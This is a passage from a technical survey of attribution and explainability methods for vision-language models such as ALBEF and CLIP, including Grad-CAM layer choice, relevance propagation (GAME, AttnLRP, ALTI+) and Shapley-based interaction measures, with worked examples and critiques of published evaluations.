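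Choosing the layer by agreement with human annotations is less suitable for explaining a score. Suppose the text tokens receive information about the dog at layer 3 and the lawn at layer 5, and the matching score depends on both. Layer 3 will do better on a test of whether the map falls on the dog, so it will be chosen and the explanation will omit the lawn. This selection method makes the heat maps more likely to look right, whether or not the model bases its score on relevant parts of the image.

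The same concern applies to comparisons with human attention. In an earlier experiment, people had seen a blurred picture with a question and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. Li and colleagues compared the regions these people chose with third-layer maps from ALBEF's question-answering version on 1,374 questions. The rank correlation was 0.205. They call this high and conclude that the model uses appropriate regions, but it is a weak correlation, since 1 would be perfect agreement. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which combines attention and gradients to explain whole answers from vision-language models, also makes comparisons with human attention and reports a rank correlation more than 46% above that of earlier methods. But a faithful map can do badly on such a test if the model relies on regions that people don't, like the classifier that recognised a car by the road beneath it.

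Picking the best of six layers, however, is unlikely to account for a lead of more than 20 points over the earlier methods on the validation set. Because the maps include the gradient of the matching score, the grounding results suggest that the score often responds to content from the named object in layer 3. They don't show how much of the score this accounts for or what else it depends on.

The speech results suggest that the best layer depends on how a model produces its output. Papi and colleagues found the closest agreement with masking in the later layers, which were the last of six in the English model and layers 8 to 10 of 12 in the largest one. A speech model predicts each word from that word's own position, so the word's attention still matters in the last layer, whereas in ALBEF's last layer only the class token's attention matters. This may partly explain why a middle layer of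 ALBEF gave the best results when averaged over all the words, though the two teams also used different criteria.

A better criterion for choosing a layer to explain the match would use the matching score. One could make a map from each layer, remove the patches it ranks highest, and choose the layer for which the score falls fastest over held-out pairs. This would still use only one layer, so combining all six is a more direct solution.

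### How papers report these maps

Even with the score and the model fixed, a caption can have many "Grad-CAM" maps. In ALBEF, the map depends on which of six layers is used, whether gradients are pooled or kept separate, whether negative values are removed before or after averaging over heads, and whether the map uses the class token's row or an average over all the tokens. That makes 48 combinations, a few of which give the same map. For an ordinary ViT classifier, Wall and colleagues count well over 100. They drew many of these maps for one photograph of a terrier that the model classified correctly. Some covered the dog, some covered its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog.

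To see how researchers deal with this, Wall and colleagues searched major computer vision and machine learning venues and the journal *IEEE Access* for papers published since 2021. They read 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers.

| What the paper cited for its method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A transformer version it clearly used, or its own justification | 26 |
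| A transformer version, without saying whether it used it | 18 |
| Only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam | 17 |
| Nothing | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 present their own method and 13 use an existing one. Eight of the latter use ALBEF's, so although the ALBEF paper describes it only briefly, it is the closest thing the field has to a standard method for cross-attention.

In their audit, Wall and colleagues checked how well papers described their heat maps but didn't test whether the maps were faithful. Some of the 101 papers may have used sound code without describing it, and a fully specified method can still give a poor explanation. In 135 of the 175 papers, the heat maps served only as illustrations, where a vague description does limited harm. Another 23 fed the maps into a larger system and 17 used them for measurements, so in those 40 papers an unstated choice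 of layer or averaging could change the results.

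## Propagating relevance through all the layers

A map from one of ALBEF's cross-attention layers leaves out the other five and the self-attention in all three networks. Chefer, Gur and Wolf published a method in 2021 that uses the attention maps of every layer. Later papers call it GAE, GAME or GenAtt, and Zhao and colleagues compared it with Grad-ECLIP on CLIP under the name GAME. Like the single-layer maps, the 2021 method takes one forward pass and one backward pass and does not modify the model.

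### The rules

The method keeps running tables of how much each token's current vector depends on each original input token. $R^{tt}$ has a row and a column for each text token, and $R^{ii}$ does the same for the image. $R^{ti}$ has a row for each text token and a column for each image token, and $R^{it}$ is the reverse. Before the first attention layer every token depends only on itself, so the starting values are

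$$R^{tt}=I,\qquad R^{ii}=I,\qquad R^{ti}=0,\qquad R^{it}=0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Each attention layer then updates the tables, in the order in which the model runs them. The method first reduces the layer's $H$ heads to a single map, using the gradient of the score $s$:

$$\bar A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^h}\odot A^h\Big)$$

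The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. ALBEF's own heat maps use the same product, but here the rows for different tokens stay separate.

If the layer is self-attention among the text tokens, the update is

$$R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A\,R^{tt},\qquad R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+\bar A\,R^{ti}$$

If the "frisbee" token already has a relevance of 0.5 for some patch, and the class token's entry for "frisbee" in $\bar A$ is 0.2, the class token gains $0.2\times0.5=0.1$ for that patch. Such gains are added to the old table because the residual connection keeps the token's old vector.

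For cross-attention, the method first normalises the self-attention tables. It subtracts the identity, divides each row by its sum, and adds the identity back:

$$\hat R=R-I,\qquad \bar R_{mn}=\frac{\hat R_{mn}}{\sum_k\hat R_{mk}}+I_{mn}$$

If a patch's row is $(1.02,\,0.06,\,0.02)$, subtracting the identity leaves $(0.02,\,0.06,\,0.02)$. Scaling this to sum to 1 and adding the identity back gives $(1.2,\,0.6,\,0.2)$. The second patch now counts half as much as the first, up from about a seventeenth. Chefer and colleagues normalise because they want a token's own content and the content it took from its context to count equally, and the gradients would otherwise make the context's share very small. The drawback is that every token's context gets the same total weight, whether or not it mattered much.

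The update for text tokens that attend to the image is

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{ii}$$

The factor on the right passes credit from each patch vector back to the patches it drew content from in the image encoder. The factor on the left is harder to justify. In the self-attention rule, a row of $R^{ti}$ stands for a token's current vector, but transposing $\bar R^{tt}$ makes the new rows stand for original words. If "frisbee" drew on the class token in an earlier layer and now attends to the disc, the class token's row gets credit for the disc before any information about the disc has reached that token. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) omits this factor from the cross-attention update.

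A final rule covers models whose image tokens also attend to the text. Their vectors already contain some text by the time the words attend to them, so the words gain text relevance as well:

$$R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A\,R^{it}$$

### The version for ALBEF

In ALBEF the text attends to the image but not the reverse, so $R^{it}$ stays at zero and the final rule adds nothing. Chefer and colleagues describe this case for encoder-decoder models, in which one network encodes the input and a second network's tokens attend to the fixed output. Their two-way version for LXMERT requires attention maps from image to text, which ALBEF doesn't have.

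For a ten-token caption and a picture of 384 by 384 pixels, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Run ALBEF on the pair and store the attention maps of all 30 attention layers: 12 in the image encoder, 6 in the text encoder, and 6 self-attention and 6 cross-attention layers in the multimodal encoder.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-odds $s$ with respect to every map, and form $\bar A$ for each layer.
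3. Set $R^{ii}$ to the 577-by-577 identity, $R^{tt}$ to the 10-by-10 identity, and $R^{ti}$ to a 10-by-577 table of zeros.
4. Go through the image encoder's layers from first to last, updating $R^{ii}\leftarrow R^{ii}+\bar A R^{ii}$.
5. Do the same for $R^{tt}$ with the text encoder's layers.
6. In each fusion layer, apply the self-attention rule to $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ti}$, then normalise $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ and apply the cross-attention rule to $R^{ti}$.
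7. Take the class token's row of $R^{ti}$ and draw it over the picture in the same way as a single-layer map.

The class token's row of $R^{tt}$ gives the word attributions. Step 5 does not apply to BLIP's matching score, because BLIP's text network has cross-attention from the first layer onward.

The two-patch example has no self-attention, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ stay at the identity and the cross-attention rule just adds each layer's $\bar A$ to $R^{ti}$. This gives the same sum over both layers as before, 0.21 for patch 1 and 0.88 for patch 2, so both patches appear on one map.

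### Tests on LXMERT, VisualBERT and DETR

Chefer and colleagues ran their tests on LXMERT and VisualBERT with 10,000 questions about images. They removed image regions or words step by step and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The usual deletion test removes the most relevant parts first. They also ran one that removes the least relevant parts first, which should leave accuracy high. The score is the area under the accuracy curve. It can't reach zero because the model can often guess the answer from the remaining input.

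DETR, an object detector, has a structure closer to ALBEF's. Each of its output tokens stands for one possible object and attends to an encoded image that stays fixed. The team turned each detected object's row of relevance scores into an outline and compared it with the true outlines in 5,000 MS COCO images.

The other methods were not designed for cross-attention, so the team adapted them. Rollout multiplies the raw attention maps of successive layers. Transformer attribution, an earlier method from the same team, works like GAME inside self-attention but replaces the attention weights in $\bar A$ with values from a more complicated backward calculation. Partial LRP uses such values only to weight the heads of the last layer. For DETR, the table gives average precision, where higher is better.

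| Method | LXMERT images, least relevant first (higher is better) | LXMERT images, most relevant first (lower is better) | DETR outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 63.24 | 51.10 | 13.1 |
| Transformer attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 7.2 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 61.34 | 54.17 | 5.6 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 4.7 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 60.08 | 59.21 | 2.3 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 0.1 |

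The lead on LXMERT's images is consistent but small. Removing words instead left GAME and Transformer attribution nearly tied (48.70 against 48.24, and 21.61 against 21.68). This is expected because word attributions depend mostly on the self-attention rule that both methods share. The two methods also gave similar results on VisualBERT, which has only self-attention, with GAME ahead on words.

The lead on DETR is much larger, but the test was lenient. An outline counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by 20%, instead of the usual 50%, and small objects were left out. The team reports that with a stricter threshold, GAME did two to three times better than chance and the other methods only slightly better. The test also measures whether a map covers the detected object, which isn't the same as faithfulness.

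When Chefer and colleagues removed normalisation, DETR's score fell from 13.1 to 11.7. When they removed the two self-attention factors from the cross-attention rule, it fell to 11.5. On LXMERT's images, removing these factors made one result worse (62.18) and the other slightly better (50.57). They attribute the small effect to LXMERT's input having only 36 detected regions. ALBEF has 577 image vectors that have already mixed over 12 layers, so it probably resembles DETR more in this respect. The researchers removed both factors together, so the test can't show whether the odd transposed one helps.

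### What the rules leave out

Value vectors enter the calculation only through the gradient, which reduces the effect of each one to a single number. Suppose the "frisbee" token gets colour information from one patch and shape information from another, and the class token later uses the colour while the "catching" token uses the shape. The rules assign relevance to both patches whenever either token attends to "frisbee", because they don't track which part of the "frisbee" vector a later token used.

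The rules also treat feed-forward steps as if they left each vector unchanged. These steps don't move content between tokens, but they can strengthen or suppress what a token has just taken in. The gradient only partly reflects this effect.

Setting negative products to zero in $\bar A$ removes negative evidence. This matters for the matching score because ALBEF was trained to produce it partly on captions with the right gist and one wrong detail. For a photograph of a blue frisbee and the caption "a dog catching a red frisbee", the most useful map would show what counted against the match. Running the method on $-s$, the log-odds of "not matched", produces that map.

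A less obvious problem is that the rules use the gradient more than once. Each $\bar A$ already includes the effect on the final score, and the rules then multiply several together. For example, two patches might each add 0.1 to the log-odds, one that the class token attends to directly and one that reaches it only through a word that carries nothing else. If we ignore the normalisation, the rules give the direct patch 0.1 but the other $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) make the related objection that Transformer attribution approximates the square of the relevance.

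As a result, choosing between log-odds and probability changes the patches' relative relevance, whereas in a single-layer map it changes only the scale. At a probability of 0.99, the gradients of the probability are about a hundred times smaller than those of the log-odds, so the two patches get about 0.001 and 0.000001. The tenfold difference between them becomes a thousandfold one, and the indirect routes contribute almost nothing.

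Huang and colleagues tried to improve the treatment of residual connections by computing, for each layer, how much the old vectors and the newly attended content matter to the output, and weighting the two parts accordingly. They tested this on question-answering models built from CLIP's encoders and a small additional network, with cross-attention in one version. Their method did better than GAME when they removed words, but for images they claim an advantage only over rollout. *GLIMPSE* also weights attention by its positive gradient, but gives more important heads more weight instead of averaging them equally.

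### Weak results on CLIP

CLIP has no cross-attention, so only the self-attention rule applies. *No Token Left Behind* (2022) describes running the rule separately in the image encoder and the text encoder, using gradients of the similarity score. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of image heat maps on ImageNet, this method did far worse than Grad-ECLIP.

Nobody seems to have isolated the cause, but summing over layers is a likely one. CLIP's cosine is at most 1 and its gradients are small, so products of several $\bar A$ are nearly zero. This leaves the class token's row close to the sum of its gradient-weighted attention over all 12 layers. Summing over all layers also hurt Grad-ECLIP's image maps. Another possible cause is that GAME multiplies by CLIP's sparse softmax weights in every layer, whereas Grad-ECLIP replaces them.

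These results don't carry over directly to ALBEF, whose log-odds can be much larger than a cosine and whose class token receives image information through cross-attention. Evidence from other models with cross-attention is mixed. DETR's results were good, but in *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) could not distinguish simplified versions of the rules from a random ordering on images of rock.

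### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) covers more of the network than GAME. It starts with the score and works backwards, dividing the relevance of each number among the inputs that produced it. For a linear step $z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, input $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4. If the output has a relevance of 2, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the final attributions should add up to the score. Negative contributions keep their sign.

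Attention and normalisation are not linear, so they need rules of their own. Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants, and according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers also skipped the feed-forward steps. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, includes both:

- When two numbers are multiplied, such as an attention weight and a value or a query and a key, each gets half of the product's relevance.
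- For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $a_i$, input $i$ gets $x_i\big(R_i-a_i\sum_jR_j\big)$, where $R_i$ is the relevance of output $i$. Some relevance stays behind in this step.
- Normalisation and the feed-forward network's activation functions pass relevance on unchanged.

The rule for normalisation would help in ALBEF, where gradient times input sums to almost zero at every normalisation step. Halving the relevance at each product prevents the double counting that the full gradient causes, but it also weakens long routes. In the two-patch example, the score of 0.881 is the product of patch 2's attention weight and its value, so each gets 0.440. The softmax rule passes 0.105 of the weight's 0.440 to patch 2's query-key score and keeps the other 0.335. The query and the key get 0.052 each. The query came entirely from patch 1, so if the equal weights in layer 1 count as constants,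 patch 1 gets 0.052 and patch 2 gets 0.493.

Another weakness of the softmax rule is that adding the same constant to every query-key score can change the attribution, even though it has no effect on the output. Scores of −2 and 0 give the same attention weights as 0 and 2, but with −2 and 0 the rule would assign the 0.105 to patch 1's score instead of patch 2's.

On real models, however, AttnLRP did better than GAME. Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of the input from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. For a ViT-Base classifier on ImageNet, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and GAME 2.60, with random attributions at 0.01. Most of this gain comes from a different rule for linear layers rather than from the new attention rules. Ali and colleagues' version scored 2.53, and it rose to 6.06 with the new linear-layer rule, which favours positive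 contributions and so reduces noise. This rule has a setting that needs tuning for each vision model.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested Flan-T5-XL, a text model with cross-attention, on questions about passages in which people had marked the answer. AttnLRP and GAME each gave a marked token the highest value 94% of the time, but AttnLRP's positive attributions overlapped the marked text more closely (0.84 against 0.53, where 1 is perfect). Ali and colleagues' version reached 0.83, so taking the attention weights into account made little difference to the overlap. The test assumes that the model relied only on the marked words.

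AttnLRP needs a rule for every operation in the network, which makes it harder to implement than GAME. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to make this easier by applying LRP automatically to the operations that software records for computing gradients. *Revisiting LRP* criticises such methods for ignoring information about each token's position, which means that relevance no longer adds up to the score. ALBEF adds this information to the patch vectors before the first layer, so the sum of a patch vector's relevance after that addition includes both content and position.

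### ALTI+

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) introduced ALTI+ in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. It measures how much each predicted word depends on the original sentence and how much on the translation so far. Applied to ALBEF, it would measure how much the class token's final vector depends on the image and how much on the caption.

The method uses whole value vectors. It writes the output $y$ of an attention step, including the residual connection, as a sum of one vector $T_j$ per input token. A token's contribution depends on how close its vector comes to the whole output:

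$$c_j=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\|y\|_1-\|y-T_j\|_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\|y\|_1-\|y-T_k\|_1\big)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in a vector. If $T_1=(3,0)$ and $T_2=(0,1)$, then $y=(3,1)$ and the contributions are 0.75 and 0.25. ALTI+ multiplies the contribution tables of successive layers, so it traces content from a patch through a word to the class token without squaring the content's effect.

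However, the contributions describe what went into the class token's vector and don't depend on the matching score, so a patch that lowers the score can contribute as much as one that raises it. ALTI+ also leaves out the feed-forward steps and treats the attention weights as constants. In the two-patch example, patch 1 affects only the attention weights, so ALTI+ gives it a contribution of zero.

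| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.210 | 0.881 |
| AttnLRP | 0.052 | 0.493 |
| ALTI+ (share of the output) | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in score when the patch is set to zero | 0.381 | 0.881 |

The example isolates the effect of attention weights, so it favours GAME. A model in which most of the image information reaches the class token through value vectors would favour the other two methods.

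### Use on ALBEF and BLIP

No published work appears to test GAME's full rules on ALBEF or BLIP. Work on the BLIP family has mostly used simpler maps. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) compares raw attention and Grad-CAM in each of the 12 layers of BLIP's captioning network. *ELIP* (2025) shows raw cross-attention for the matching score of BLIP-2, BLIP's successor.

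Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on image classifiers and text models, and Ferrando and colleagues designed ALTI+ for translation. Neither has a well-known application to ALBEF or BLIP. GAME is the easiest of the three to try because it needs only the attention maps and their gradients, which ALBEF's single-layer heat maps already use.

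## Masking words and image regions to measure their effect

Masking methods hide parts of the image and caption, run the model again and record how the score changes. Unlike gradient and relevance methods, they don't have to trace the score back through ALBEF's fusion layers. They need only inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works for CLIP's cosine similarity, ALBEF's matching score or a chat model's logits. However, the model has to run many times, often on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

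Hiding one part at a time isn't enough to separate individual effects from joint ones. In the two-patch example, zeroing patch 1 lowers the score by 0.381 and zeroing patch 2 lowers it by 0.881. The drops add up to 1.262, more than the full score of 0.881, because each includes the effect that needs both patches.

### Shapley values

Shapley values solve this by averaging over many combinations of hidden and visible parts. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the words and image regions, and the winnings are the score. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the parts in the set $S$ are visible, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts. If the parts appear one by one in random order, the Shapley value of part $j$ is the average change in the score when $j$ appears:

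$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

The values add up to the difference between the score for the full input and the score with everything hidden.

For the two-patch example, suppose that hiding a patch means setting its values to zero in both layers while keeping its keys.

| Visible patches | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Patch 1 | 0 |
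| Patch 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.881 |

Patch 1 adds nothing to the score if it appears first and 0.381 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.19. Patch 2 adds 0.5 if it appears first and 0.881 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is 0.69. The two values add up to the whole score.

Deleting hidden patches from the sequence changes the Shapley values, because patch 2 alone then scores 1. If we set the score without any patches to 0, the values become −0.06 for patch 1 and 0.94 for patch 2. Patch 1 now appears to count against the match, although the model is the same.

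### Text and image shares in MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) used Shapley values in *MM-SHAP* to measure how much models rely on the text and how much on the image. They tested CLIP, LXMERT and four fine-tuned versions of ALBEF. The procedure for a single image-text pair has five steps.

1. Divide the picture into square tiles, with more tiles for longer captions so that the two sides have similar numbers of parts. Most pairs in their tests had 16 tiles.
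2. Hide a random set of words and tiles. Hidden words become BERT's mask token, and the pixels of hidden tiles become zero.
3. Run the model and record its match probability (or, for CLIP, the similarity).
4. Repeat this for $2p+1$ random sets, where $p$ is the number of words and tiles, and estimate the Shapley values from the results.
5. Add up the absolute values on each side and compute the text share:

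$$\text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

With about 40 parts, this takes 81 runs, whereas testing every possible combination would take roughly a trillion. On an NVIDIA Titan X graphics card, one image-text pair took about 2 seconds for ALBEF, 3 for CLIP and 15 for LXMERT. Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many samples when they examined individual pairs.

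The table gives their results on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each correct caption with one that has a wrong phrase, such as a number or an action. The last column shows how often the model scored the correct caption higher.

| Model | Average text share | Correct caption scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, tuned for retrieval on MS COCO | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| ALBEF, tuned for retrieval on Flickr30K | 60.6% | 72.1% |
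| ALBEF, tuned for grounding on RefCOCO+ | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| ALBEF, tuned for question answering | 62.4% | 50.7% |
| CLIP | 50.7% | 64.0% |
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 59.6% |

Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that ALBEF relies more on text, LXMERT relies more on the image, and CLIP relies on both about equally. This helped to settle a dispute between earlier studies, which had each found that all the models they tested favoured the same modality but had disagreed about which one it was. The results cover models from 2019 to 2021, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

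Even for these models, the labels depend on the input. Replacing the correct captions of MS COCO pictures with random ones raised LXMERT's text share from 35.5% to 62.8%, but lowered that of the ALBEF version tuned on MS COCO from 63.4% to 54.3%. On this test, LXMERT relied more on the image for matching pairs and more on the text for mismatched ones.

### What a text share can hide

CLIP's share of about 50% could come entirely from effects that need one word and one image tile together. Shapley values give half of each such effect to the word and half to the tile, so the text and image totals would be equal even if neither input could produce any of the score alone.

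When an effect depends on more words than image tiles, the text gets a larger share of the credit. If "red" and "frisbee" raise the score only together with the tile that shows a red frisbee, each of the three gets a third of the increase, so the text gets two thirds. ALBEF's higher text share might therefore come from matching whole phrases to regions rather than from making little use of the image. MM-SHAP has no separate term for interactions, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

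Another problem with the absolute values is that they make the text share depend on the size of the tiles as well as on the model. Suppose "frisbee" has an interaction of +4 with one tile and −2 with another. The word's Shapley value is 1 and the tiles' values are 2 and −1. The signed totals are equal, but the absolute totals are 1 for the text and 3 for the image, which gives a text share of 25%. If a coarser grid merges the two tiles, the merged tile's value is 1 and the text share becomes 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank took absolute values because they wanted to count every active part, whether it raised or lowered the score.

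Sixteen tiles also give a very coarse heat map. In a fine-tuned ALBEF, each tile of a 384-by-384 picture covers 36 of the model's patches, so a frisbee and the dog's mouth may well fall in the same tile.

With 81 runs for 40 unknown values, the estimates are noisy. The researchers argue that the noise averages out over a dataset, and they found that the number of samples had very little effect on the averages. This argument is reasonable for signed values, but when absolute values are used, noise makes a part with no effect appear to have one, which pulls the text and image shares towards the ratio of words to tiles.

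Some of the measured change may also come from the mask itself rather than from the loss of the word or region it hides. ALBEF was trained to fill in masked words, but a caption with most of its words masked is still unusual. A black tile over part of the image isn't neutral either, since it might fit a caption about a night sky.

A model's text share is a poor guide to how well it matches images and captions. The version of ALBEF tuned for question answering called every VALSE caption a mismatch and ranked pairs at chance level, yet its text share was close to that of the best version. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it a strength that the share doesn't depend on accuracy, because a model can use the right evidence and still give a wrong answer. The signed values for single words are more informative. In one example, they changed "phone" to "keyboard" in a caption. The word "keyboard" raised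 CLIP's and LXMERT's scores but lowered ALBEF's, though not by enough for ALBEF to reject the caption.

### The case against separate explanations

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop relying on single-modality explanations for models that combine several kinds of input. Its main example is a model that uses a chest X-ray and a clinical note to diagnose pneumonia. A heat map marks regions of the lungs, and a separate word map marks phrases in the note. Both maps look plausible, but the model did not use the X-ray and based its answer on the words "common cold".

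The X-ray example describes a real danger, but it doesn't show that separate maps cause it. If the model ignores the X-ray, a faithful image attribution is close to zero everywhere. The image map looks convincing only if the method is unfaithful or the software rescales each map to its own maximum. A picture with a red frisbee and a blue ball better illustrates the point about interactions. The image map can highlight both objects and the text map can highlight "red", "frisbee", "blue" and "ball", but neither shows whether the model matched "red" to the frisbee or to the ball.

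Agarwal proposes three requirements for better explanations. Explanations should change when removing a modality changes the output. The parts they highlight should be both sufficient and necessary for the output. And they should stay stable under small changes to the input. For the first, let $\Delta f_m$ be the change in the output when a neutral input replaces modality $m$, and let $\Delta E_m$ be the change in the explanation for that modality. There must then be constants $\alpha_m>0$ and $\beta_m\ge 0$ such that, for all inputs,

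$$\Delta E_m\ge\alpha_m\,\Delta f_m-\beta_m$$

This requirement is too weak as written. A match probability can change by at most 1, so choosing $\beta_m=\alpha_m$ makes the right-hand side zero or negative, and every explanation passes. The requirement would need a fixed, small $\beta_m$.

Removing a whole modality is also a poor test for image-text matching. If the caption is wrong, ALBEF should give a low match probability with either the picture or a blank image, so $\Delta f_m$ is near zero even if the model relied heavily on the picture to detect the error. Parcalabescu and Frank make the same objection to measures based on accuracy.

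The sufficiency and necessity requirement involves altering one modality at a time while leaving the other intact. Separate maps for the text and the image could therefore meet it without showing which word goes with which region, and this omission was the main complaint against such maps. To show these matches, an explanation needs a score for each pair of word and region.

### Interactions between words and patches

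The interaction of parts $i$ and $j$, when the parts in $S$ are also visible, is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

In the two-patch example, this is $0.881-0-0.5+0=0.381$. The full explanation is 0 for patch 1 alone, 0.5 for patch 2 alone and 0.381 for the pair. It shows that patch 1 matters only when patch 2 is present, which can't be seen from the Shapley values of 0.19 and 0.69.

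With more parts, the interaction depends on what else is visible, so a method has to average over many sets $S$. Baniecki and colleagues do this for CLIP with a method called FIxLIP. They approximate the score of every masked input with a constant, a term for each visible part and a term for each visible pair:

$$\hat v(S)=e_0+\sum_{i\in S}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}e_{ij}$$

They choose the terms that minimise the weighted squared error

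$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}\big(v(S)-\hat v(S)\big)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that each part stays visible. At $p=0.5$ all masks count equally, while $p=0.7$ gives more weight to masks that leave most of the input visible. The resulting pair terms are weighted Banzhaf interactions. Shapley values give the same total weight to each possible number of visible parts, so nearly empty inputs count for much more than they do under Banzhaf weighting.

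Giving part $i$ the value $e_i+p\sum_j e_{ij}$ recovers an ordinary heat map from the pair terms. For the two patches, $p=0.5$ gives 0.19 and 0.69, the same as the Shapley values. But $p=0.7$ gives 0.27 and 0.77, which add up to more than the score, so weighted Banzhaf values are less suitable for dividing a score into shares.

In the four-picture test that Grad-ECLIP and ordinary Shapley values did badly on, FIxLIP with $p=0.7$ scored between 0.81 and 0.85 regardless of the number of named objects. The score is the proportion of word-patch interactions with the right sign, which is positive for a word and its own object and negative for a word and another object. This assumes that CLIP links each word to the right object.

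In one example from CLIP, the strongest interaction was between the text token "doll" and a patch showing the printed word "dollar". A heat map for the whole caption could have highlighted that patch without showing its link to "doll".

FIxLIP also found parts whose removal raised the similarity above its original value. It became less faithful as the number of patches grew, partly because the number of pairs grows much faster. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, there are 25,425 pairs. For inputs this large, FIxLIP either kept the 72 parts with the largest individual effects, leaving 2,556 pairs, or used only the 5,880 pairs of a text token and a patch.

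### Second-order attributions from gradients

Moeller and colleagues get word-patch interactions from gradients, without masking parts at random. As the discussion of additive models explained, they start from a four-term difference between the real inputs, a black image $r_a$ and a caption $r_b$ of padding tokens. For a dual encoder, the interaction of image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

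$J^a_{ki}$ measures how strongly image feature $i$ affects channel $k$ of the image vector, averaged over 50 steps between the black image and the real one. $J^b_{kj}$ does the same for the text. The sum of all the $A_{ij}$ equals the four-term difference, apart from the error of using finitely many steps.

The team tested this on OpenAI's CLIP by checking whether the strongest patch for an object's name fell inside the object's bounding box. On MS COCO, it did in 79.0% of cases, against 54.6% for a simpler gradient method. They usually computed the attributions at a late hidden layer, where a patch's vector already contains information from its surroundings, so the vectors correspond only approximately to places in the picture.

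For pictures with two different named objects, the interaction between a word and the object it names was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the interaction with the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch between a word and a region therefore often lowers CLIP's score. Grad-ECLIP's heat maps don't show this because they set negative values to zero.

In the four-picture test, Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.73 with one named object and 0.88 to 0.92 with two to four, slightly better than FIxLIP on the harder cases. But it did worse when used to predict which parts to keep or remove. Baniecki and colleagues, who ran that test, attribute this to the method leaving out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the same modality.

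This product form needs separate encoders, but the underlying double integral is still valid for a smooth fused score $s$:

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,(b-r_b)_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ moves the image features $x$ from their reference to their real values, and $\beta$ does the same for the text features $y$. The image and text steps can no longer run separately, so fifty steps on each side become 2,500 combinations, each of which needs second derivatives. A ten-word caption would need about 25,000 second-derivative calculations. The result would still add up to the four-term difference.

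### Shapley interactions on a fused model

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applied interaction values to CLIP and to ViLT, which processes words and patches in one sequence. For every word-patch pair, it averages $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ over $K$ random sets $S$, which takes on the order of $K$ model runs per pair. With $K=128$, one sample took 70 seconds on a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip.

This shows that pairwise masking is practical for a fused model, but there is little evidence for the explanations. Wang and Wang summarise each example by its synergy ratio, which is the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. They take a ratio above 0.5 to mean that the picture and text mostly support each other, and one below 0.5 to mean that they conflict. In their ten representative examples, the ratio ranged from 0.41 to 0.62. Random noise around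 zero would give about 0.5, so most of these ratios can't support a conclusion about a single example without error estimates.

The choice of score matters more for interactions than for ranking patches. Suppose two pieces of evidence each add 4 to ALBEF's log-odds. If the log-odds are −6 with both hidden, they are −2 with either one shown and 2 with both shown, so there is no interaction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.002, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.881, which give an interaction of 0.645 that comes entirely from the conversion to probabilities. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) avoids a similar problem by explaining the logarithm of a patient's predicted risk instead of the risk itself. For ALBEF, log-odds are again the better choice.

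### Comparing with other images and captions

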